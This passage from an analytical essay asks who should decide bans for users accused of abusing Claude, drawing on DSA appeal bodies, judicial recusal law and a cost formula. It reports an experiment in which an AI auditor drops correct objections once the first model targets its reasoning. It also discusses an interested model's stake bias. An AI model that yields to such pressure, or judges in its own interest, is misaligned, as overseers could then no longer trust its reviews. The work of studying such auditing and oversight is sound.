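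In the 25 cases without a reply, the auditor never wrongly approved the decision. When the first model could reply, 12 percent of cases ended with the auditor dropping a correct objection without receiving any new evidence. This comparison is a little weak because, even if the true rate were 12 percent, a set of 25 cases would contain no failures about one time in 25. Reminding the auditor to stay independent cut the failure rate from 12 percent to 4 percent. The remaining failures were all in one type of case, and in most of them the first model could read the auditor's full reasoning and aim its reply at the weak point.

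Krishnan suggests that if an auditor objects that a required fact is unproven, it should then approve the decision only if the reply proves that fact or the auditor explains why the fact is no longer required. Krishnan admits that this rule may be too strict, since a good argument can justify reading the same evidence differently. For example, a user might point out that Claude had given the same wrong answer three times before the first insult. This could reasonably change the verdict even though it is not new evidence.

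A fair procedure could let both sides speak while giving them few chances to wear the reviewer down:

1. Software sends the user the accusation and the full transcript, but no draft verdict.
2. The user and the target model each reply once, in writing, and either add evidence or point to particular messages.
3. The reviewer reads both replies with the transcript before reaching any verdict.
4. A fresh copy of the reviewer reads the two replies in the opposite order.
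5. If the verdicts differ, a person decides.

Reversing the order matters because Awuni and colleagues' judges picked a different winner in 55 percent of comparisons when the two answers changed places. The reviewer also waits for both replies before deciding, so neither reply can argue against a verdict. A user who loses can still appeal, but to a new reviewer instead of arguing with the old one. Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole, and a single reply can still be misleading.

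If the reviewer is a panel, its disagreements can also show which cases need human review. In the Meta study, the size of the initial majority among the nine judges was the best predictor of which verdicts would hold up under pressure. People could read every split decision and a random sample of the unanimous ones, since a unanimous panel can still be wrong.

### Review by the developer's staff

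Anthropic's human reviewers probably make different mistakes from Claude, and they can read the whole conversation instead of relying on Claude's summary. Both are considerable advantages over using another Claude model. But Anthropic employs them and is a party to the dispute. It might want them to restore a paying customer's account, or to show that it enforces its new rule. Even if nobody tells them what to decide, they may have a good idea of what their managers want.

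Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and granted 42,000 of the 398,000 appeals it received. The success rate was over three times that of the previous six months, when Anthropic granted 1,700 of 52,000 appeals. The increase might mean that the company made more mistakes, that its reviewers became more willing to admit them, or that one faulty filter banned thousands of innocent people who then appealed.

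These figures cover all violations and predate the ban on cruelty to Claude, so they can't show how fairly Anthropic treats people accused of it. The company also reviewed its own decisions. If its staff all mistook sarcasm for abuse, sarcastic users would lose their appeals, and the low success rate would look like evidence that the bans were correct. To find such a mistake, outsiders would have to decide a random sample of cases again without knowing the original result. The sample should include bans that nobody appealed.

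Anthropic could make its staff more independent without going outside the company. The people who hear an appeal should have had no part in the ban and should report to someone other than the head of enforcement. Their pay and prospects should not depend on how many bans they overturn. If AI models help them, the company should choose the models and write their instructions before it sees the cases, then publish both. Otherwise it could try several models and keep the one whose verdicts it liked.

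These measures make it harder for the company to influence a particular case, but the company can still change the whole system, which is the main argument for an outside body.

### What outside appeal bodies have achieved

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online services handle content and users, provides for staff review and outside review. Under Article 20, as printed in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, users can complain to a platform about its decisions, and the platform must promptly reverse any that were wrong. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make these decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

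Supervision could mean that someone reads every complaint or occasionally checks a batch of automated decisions. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) includes a parliamentary question about how the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rule.

Article 21 allows users to take a dispute to an outside body that a national regulator has certified for up to five years. The Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* confirms that this covers account suspensions, and that the body must be financially independent of platforms. Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 21 Out of Court Dispute Settlement* (2024), guidance from the Irish media regulator, adds that the people who decide disputes must be independent and impartial. Platforms must cooperate in good faith but do not have to follow the body's decisions.

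Outside bodies have overturned platforms' decisions more often than the platforms themselves have. Platforms reversed about 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users contested internally, according to Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (2026). From April 2025 to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified outside bodies, made nearly 3,000 decisions in cases where it could see the disputed content. It disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of them (*Transparency Report*, 2026).

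The cases were different, so this doesn't show that outsiders are twice as fair. Many of the Centre's disputes were about harmful posts that platforms had refused to remove. For posts that platforms had taken down, the Centre overturned 52 percent of the decisions it could review. People who take the trouble to go to an outside body may also have stronger cases.

The Centre overturned only 35 percent of the account suspensions it reviewed, which are the closest parallel to Anthropic's bans. That figure comes from fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes. In most of the others, the platform did not supply the content that had led to the suspension. The platforms therefore largely determined which suspensions the Centre could review, and they may have found it easier to supply content in cases where they were clearly right.

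When a platform sends nothing, the Centre usually decides in the user's favour by default. It made more than 7,000 default decisions during the year, 72 percent of its total. Deciding against a party that withholds evidence is sensible, but it helps the user little if the platform can ignore the result. A dispute about cruelty to Claude would depend even more on the company's cooperation, because the reviewer would need the whole conversation, whereas the Centre normally asks for only the last post that broke the rules.

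In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) compare the reports of five outside bodies. User Rights, a German body that employs some of these researchers, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of its concluded cases. Missing evidence accounts for much of this figure. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, 66 percent of decisions were based on missing information, and almost all of those favored the user.

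Platforms also differed in how often they followed User Rights' recommendations. The final outcome matched the recommendation in about 90 percent of TikTok cases, but only about 13 percent of cases involving Meta's platforms. Even a careful and impartial outside body can therefore have very little effect.

Funding is another difficulty, because users choose the body and pay nothing, while platforms cover the costs. A body that often decides for users may attract more disputes and earn more fees, much as lenient auditors in Gujarat could attract factories. Funding can also raise doubts about whether a body favours platforms. Tech Policy Press reported that Appeals Centre Europe began with a grant from the trust that runs the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded to review its moderation decisions. The Centre has nonetheless overturned 55 percent of the Facebook removals it could review,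 which doesn't look like favouritism towards Meta. Assigning disputes to certified bodies at random and paying them from a common fund would reduce both worries.

### Which AI services the European rules cover

Articles 20 and 21 of the *Digital Services Act* probably don't cover a private chat with an AI assistant. The Act's contents page lists both under the rules for online platforms, along with an exemption for small firms. The Act defines these platforms as services that store information for users and spread it to the public at their request. Facebook does this with posts, but Claude doesn't normally publish what a user types.

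On 31 August 2026, the European Commission brought OpenAI's ChatGPT under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, it classifies ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function must now undergo risk assessments and independent audits, among other duties. These may reveal general problems with how OpenAI treats users, but they don't give a banned user an outside appeal. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* mentions moderation appeals, but an appeal to OpenAI leaves the decision with an interested party.

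Anthropic accepts that the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai, but its overview does not list them. A feature that lets users publish their work might count as an online platform. If Anthropic removed something a user had published there, they might be able to take the dispute to an outside body. It is less clear whether they could do so if Anthropic closed their whole account because of insults in a private chat, even though this would also end their access to the publishing feature.

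A developer can accept outside review even when no law requires it, as Meta did when it created the Oversight Board. For bans over cruelty to a model, Anthropic would have to hand over the full conversation, with other people's private details masked, and let someone else select the reviewers. It would also have to agree in advance to restore the account if it failed to send the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe can't impose that condition on platforms, and every week it hears from frustrated users who won by default but still haven't had their case properly reviewed.

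## When an interested AI system may decide anyway

Sending every dispute to an outsider takes time and money, and the outsider will still get some of them wrong. So a strict rule that no interested AI system may ever decide also needs a defence. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, the Harvard law professor Adrian Vermeule (2012) argues against such a rule for public institutions. He calls the maxim that no one should judge their own case a "misleading half-truth" and rejects it even as a presumption with exceptions. In his view, impartiality is one good among several, and anyone who objects that an institution is judging its own case must also show that the conflict was avoidable and that avoiding it would have been better overall.

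### Institutions that judge their own cases

Vermeule's first premise is that governments constantly break the rule. American legislators vote on their own pay, and in many states they draw the districts that elect them. Federal judges rule on motions that accuse them of bias, and nobody can review a Supreme Court justice's ruling on such a motion. Many agencies decide cases they chose to bring, under rules they wrote. The rule against killing also has exceptions, such as self-defence, but they are few and well defined. Vermeule thinks the rule against judging one's own case has so many exceptions that little of it is left.

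A common practice can still be a bad one, but Vermeule's own account offers a better reply, which is that several of these arrangements include some other protection. A pay rise for members of Congress can't take effect until after the next election. Each chamber can expel its own members, but James Madison persuaded the delegates at the Philadelphia Convention of 1787 to require a two-thirds vote, so that a bare majority couldn't throw out its rivals. Vermeule calls these "substitute protections" and argues that they are sometimes better than bringing in a new judge.

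Claude's users can't vote it out, and they have no right of appeal when it ends a chat. Their protection is that ending a chat does little to them, which is a reasonable substitute for an independent judge as long as Claude has no stronger power. If Anthropic let Claude ban accounts, users would lose that protection without gaining another.

### Expertise, independence and cost

Vermeule's second premise is that impartiality competes with other things we want from a decision, including knowledge. People with a stake in a question usually have the most reason to learn about it. A judge who has heard all the evidence may also think very badly of the defendant by the end of a trial. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that such an opinion is not normally a reason for recusal, because the judge formed it by doing the job.

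One could defend Claude in the same way, since its low opinion of an abusive user comes from the conversation itself, but the judge in such a trial is watching other people's dispute. Knowledge can also often be passed on. When US agencies use separate staff for prosecuting and judging, the expertise still stays in the agency. Insiders have a better claim to decide when their knowledge is hard to write down. Defenders of legislators who draw their own districts argue that years of local experience teach things that no commission could learn from a file. Claude's claim is weaker because nearly everything it knows about an abusive user is already written down.

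Delegates at the Philadelphia Convention worried seriously about legislators' independence. Madison thought it "indecent" for legislators to set their own pay, but he also feared that legislators paid by the states would depend on the states. Alexander Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." The delegates decided to let Congress set its own salaries by law.

A model has much less independence to protect, because its developer can already retrain it or take the tool away. But the argument still partly applies. If a business that used Claude had to approve each decision to end a chat, it might refuse whenever the abusive user was a good customer. This is a reason to let Claude leave a conversation without asking permission, but not to let it choose a penalty, because it can leave whether or not anyone punishes the user.

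Vermeule uses local tennis tournaments to show how cost can lead people to judge their own disputes. Referees are too expensive for the early rounds, so each player calls the balls that land on their own side. The players have some reason to be fair, since an opponent can answer a bad call with another. But Vermeule admits that blatantly self-serving calls become more common as the match goes on.

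The example supports a limited exception for AI. The tournament pays for referees in the final rounds, when more is at stake, and a company can likewise pay for a reviewer when it is considering a ban. Unlike the players, Claude and its user are not roughly equal. A user who thinks Claude made a bad call can press a feedback button but can't make a binding call in return.

Vermeule adds that people with a stake in a dispute are more likely to act at all, which sometimes benefits everyone. This matters less for AI, because a developer can have software send every flagged chat to a reviewing model that has no grievance to motivate it.

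### Somebody has to decide last

Vermeule's third premise is that appeals have to stop somewhere. In 1816 Justice Joseph Story defended the Supreme Court's power to overturn state courts on questions of federal law. Opponents feared that federal judges would be ruling on the extent of their own power, but Story, as Vermeule reads him, argued that state judges would otherwise be ruling on the extent of theirs. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues more generally that whoever has the last word is in effect ruling on the acceptability of their own view.

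This proves that somebody's decision will go unreviewed, but not that this person must have a stake in the dispute. A final court has an interest in its own authority, but that gives it no reason to favour either driver in a lawsuit about a dented car. If a user is accused of being cruel to Claude, the final decision could be made by someone at an outside appeal body who wasn't the target of the insults and doesn't work for Anthropic.

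A more practical version of the argument is harder to answer. Critics of legislators who draw their own districts often want independent commissions to draw them instead, but politicians create those commissions and can interfere with them. In 2011 Arizona's governor and state senate fired the chair of that state's commission, whom the governor accused of favouring Democrats. Anthropic could interfere in much the same way with any reviewer it set up. It could make interference more embarrassing by appointing reviewers for fixed terms and promising to publish its reasons for any dismissal, but Anthropic would still set those rules itself.

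Vermeule is right that one has to compare the biases of the available deciders. But an insulted model starts at a disadvantage in that comparison, because it may have its own stake in the outcome as well as its developer's.

### The rule of necessity

The rule of necessity is a legal exception that lets an interested judge decide a case when no disinterested judge is available. The earliest recorded example is from 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford received permission to judge a case in which he was a party because there was no provision for appointing anyone else.

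A modern example is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Will* (1980). The US Constitution forbids Congress from reducing federal judges' pay while they are in office. In the late 1970s Congress cancelled or cut four annual cost-of-living rises for senior officials, including judges, and 13 federal trial judges sued on behalf of judges across the country. The first suit went to a judge who had taken office too late to belong to the groups suing. The justices still thought that he had an interest in the outcome, and that they did too.

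The law on recusal didn't mention such a situation. The justices concluded that Congress had assumed another judge would always be free to take over, and had not meant to leave anyone without a court. They then decided the case, finding for the judges on two of the four years and against them on the other two. They didn't award themselves everything they could have, though that doesn't prove they were impartial.

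Sometimes the party most threatened by judges' interest in a case still wants them to hear it. In a later dispute over judges' pay, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* relied on the rule of necessity, even though the government was being asked to pay. The government wanted to challenge an old Supreme Court precedent, which only the Supreme Court could overturn.

Vermeule doubts that the rule is necessary. He suggests that if every judge has a stake, perhaps the case should not go ahead, since federal judges decline to hear cases for many other reasons. He thinks the best defence of the rule is that it helps protect judges from politicians who might cut their pay in retaliation.

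The rule also covers emergencies. The American Bar Association's model code gives the example of the only judge available to hear an urgent request for a temporary restraining order, which stops someone from doing something until a fuller hearing. The judge must disclose the conflict on the record and try to transfer the case as soon as practicable. Under Maine's Code of Judicial Conduct (*Me. Code. Jud. Cond. 2.11*, 2015), a judge who stays on because stepping aside would cause a "failure of justice" must also explain why, and must leave if a transfer later becomes possible.

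An AI company can rarely claim necessity. Unlike the judges in *Will*, who couldn't create a disinterested federal judge, a company can hire a reviewer or pay an outside body. If no reviewer is available, it is usually because the company chose not to pay for one. Anthropic already has a Safeguards Team that can suspend users, so it couldn't argue that Claude was the only possible judge of a ban. Because leaving an insult unpunished is seldom disastrous, Anthropic could also follow Vermeule's suggestion and not decide.

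The claim that no one else can decide is more plausible when someone has to act within seconds, though a fresh instance of the model can usually read the transcript in that time. The claim is stronger for a model running on a laptop with no internet connection, because the only other reader available may be another copy of the same model. For an ordinary chat service, the power to end a chat is easier to defend on the ground that mistakes do very little harm.

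### Delay, volume and provocation

A company that sends decisions elsewhere will act more slowly, and the abuse may continue in the meantime. Hamilton made a similar argument for letting the president alone pardon rebels, because an offer made at the right moment might end a revolt and even an hour's delay could be fatal. But Claude can stop the abuse immediately by closing the chat, and the decision about the user's account can then wait until Monday. If the user continues in new chats, a short automatic pause can stop that.

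The delay may instead harm the user if the account stays frozen while a reviewer works through a backlog. The pause should therefore end after a fixed time, even if no one has reached a decision.

The number of cases is a more serious problem. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 5-302.7. Responsibility to decide* warns judges that stepping aside burdens their colleagues. In an opinion about a judge whose election opponent was a government lawyer, the Arkansas Judicial Discipline & Disability Commission turned to the rule of necessity partly because recusal would have come up in many cases.

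A company can limit how many cases people review by sending them only the serious decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Claude ended 100,000 chats a month and that 2,000 of them led someone to propose a penalty. Reviewing those 2,000 at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. Reading a random one percent of the ended chats at the same pace would take another 83 hours. The sample is worth reading because small mistakes add up. If Claude's stake caused it to end 5 percent of the chats wrongly, 5,000 people a month would lose a conversation.

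A user might also abuse a model on purpose to disqualify it. Courts have faced a much more serious form of this tactic, as in *United States v. Holland* (2008), where a defendant obtained his judge's home telephone number and left at least one threatening message before his sentencing. The Ninth Circuit held that the judge could reasonably treat the message as an attempt to manipulate the court and did not have to step aside.

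A genuine threat, unlike one made to get a new judge, can require recusal. An earlier Ninth Circuit ruling (2006) described a case in which a man named Nettles had tried to arrange for someone to carry out his threat. He had no case pending at the time, so he couldn't have been trying to get a new judge, and recusal was required. In the Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Anderson* (1998), the conflict also arose without any trick. Anderson's lawyer had testified against the trial judge before an investigating committee, but only because he was subpoenaed. The appeals court cancelled Anderson's sentence because the judge should have stepped aside.

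Courts also discourage weak requests for recusal. In *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Bilzerian*, a federal court repeated the principle that judges have as much duty to hear a case when there is no reason for recusal as to step aside when there is one. The Eleventh Circuit's *In re Evergreen Security, Ltd* (2009) concerned a lawyer whom a bankruptcy court had penalized for how he sought a judge's recusal.

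A judge in these cases has to work out whether a threat was sincere, which would be very difficult from a chat transcript. A company can mostly avoid the question by sending every proposed ban to an independent reviewer, because a user then gains nothing by insulting Claude first. Claude can still keep its power to end the chat.

Even so, if the company responded to abuse by moving the conversation to another model, a user whose request Claude had refused could insult Claude until a more compliant model took over. The replacement should therefore judge only the alleged abuse and not take up the user's original request.

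### A rule for choosing who decides

Vermeule leaves the weighing of these costs to "informed guesswork". A simple formula at least shows what one has to guess. Let *b* be the stake bias, meaning the extra share of decisions that go wrong because the decider has a stake. Let *H* be the harm of a wrong decision, *D* the cost of waiting for an outsider, and *e* the extra share of decisions that the outsider gets wrong, for example by missing a private joke. The interested system should decide only if:

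$$bH < D + eH$$

The numbers in the table are invented. They measure harm in wrongly ended chats, and a wrongful ban counts as 100 of those. The AI system's stake in the dispute makes 5 in 100 of its decisions wrong, while the outsider makes 1 extra mistake in 100. Waiting does half as much harm as wrongly ending a chat.

| | Ending a chat | Banning an account |
|---|---|---|
| Harm of a wrong decision, *H* | 1 | 100 |
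| Cost of letting the interested system decide, *bH* | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.05 × 100 = 5 |
| Cost of sending the decision out, *D* + *eH* | 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.51 | 0.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.5 |
| Who should decide | The interested system | An outsider |

When the stake bias is larger than the outsider's extra error, one can rearrange the formula to find the harm at which the answer changes:

$$H = \frac{D}{b-e} = \frac{0.5}{0.05-0.01} = 12.5$$

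With these numbers, Claude should decide any case where a wrong decision would be less than 12.5 times as bad as wrongly ending a chat. That limit might let Claude decide on a short suspension, which seems too permissive. The mistake is assuming that delay does the same harm in every case. Once Claude has closed the chat, most of the urgency is gone. If the harm from waiting is then only 0.05, the limit falls to 1.25 and an outsider should decide on the suspension.

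Nobody knows the real values. The stake bias is the most important gap because nobody has measured it for disputes like these. With the numbers in the table, Claude would be the better judge of bans if its bias were below 0.015. If the loss from waiting were only 0.05, the bias would have to be below 0.0105, which is barely more than the outsider's extra error. A developer could estimate the outsider's error by having several people read the same transcripts.

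The cost of delay, *D*, depends partly on whether abuse hurts the model, and people disagree sharply about that. Goa reports that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself a 15 to 20 percent chance of being conscious, and that the researcher Kyle Fish estimated 15 percent in 2025. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, and Pope Leo XIV have rejected the idea that AI could be conscious. If they are right, continued abuse wastes little more than some computing time, and *D* comes mainly from the review. If *D* is below 0.04, even the decision to end a chat would go to an outsider.

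Harm is easier to assess, because losing an account is clearly much worse than losing a chat. Whether it is 100 or 1,000 times as bad is a matter of judgment, but either figure makes a stronger case for having an outsider decide than 10 would.

The formula counts wrongly punishing someone as no worse than wrongly letting them off, which most people would reject. It also leaves out how the decision looks. Even if tests showed that Claude had no bias, a banned user who had insulted Claude might reasonably prefer that someone else decide the case.

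### Limits on an interested decision

When an interested system does decide, it should settle only what can't wait. Claude should therefore decide whether to continue the conversation, but not whether the user broke a rule.

The decision should also expire if it goes further than closing a chat, which hardly needs a time limit. The company has little reason to hurry if a restriction lasts until a reviewer lifts it. It has more reason if the restriction ends after a few hours unless a reviewer extends it, because the restriction then lapses when the company is slow.

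The duty to disclose a conflict on the record is easy to apply to AI systems. Software could save the full transcript with a note of a few lines, identifying the model that ended the chat and the messages that prompted it to do so, and recording that the model was the target of the alleged abuse. The user should be able to see this note. A reviewer would then not have to ask Claude to reconstruct its reasons later.

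Somebody else should then check the decision, as when a judge hands over an urgent case. Checking every closed chat would be excessive, so a random sample would have to do, along with any chat the company wanted to use as evidence for a ban. The reviewer needs the power to reopen a chat and remove any mark against the user. The company should decide in advance how many wrongful closures it will tolerate. If the sample shows more than that, the company should restrict the tool until it fixes the problem.
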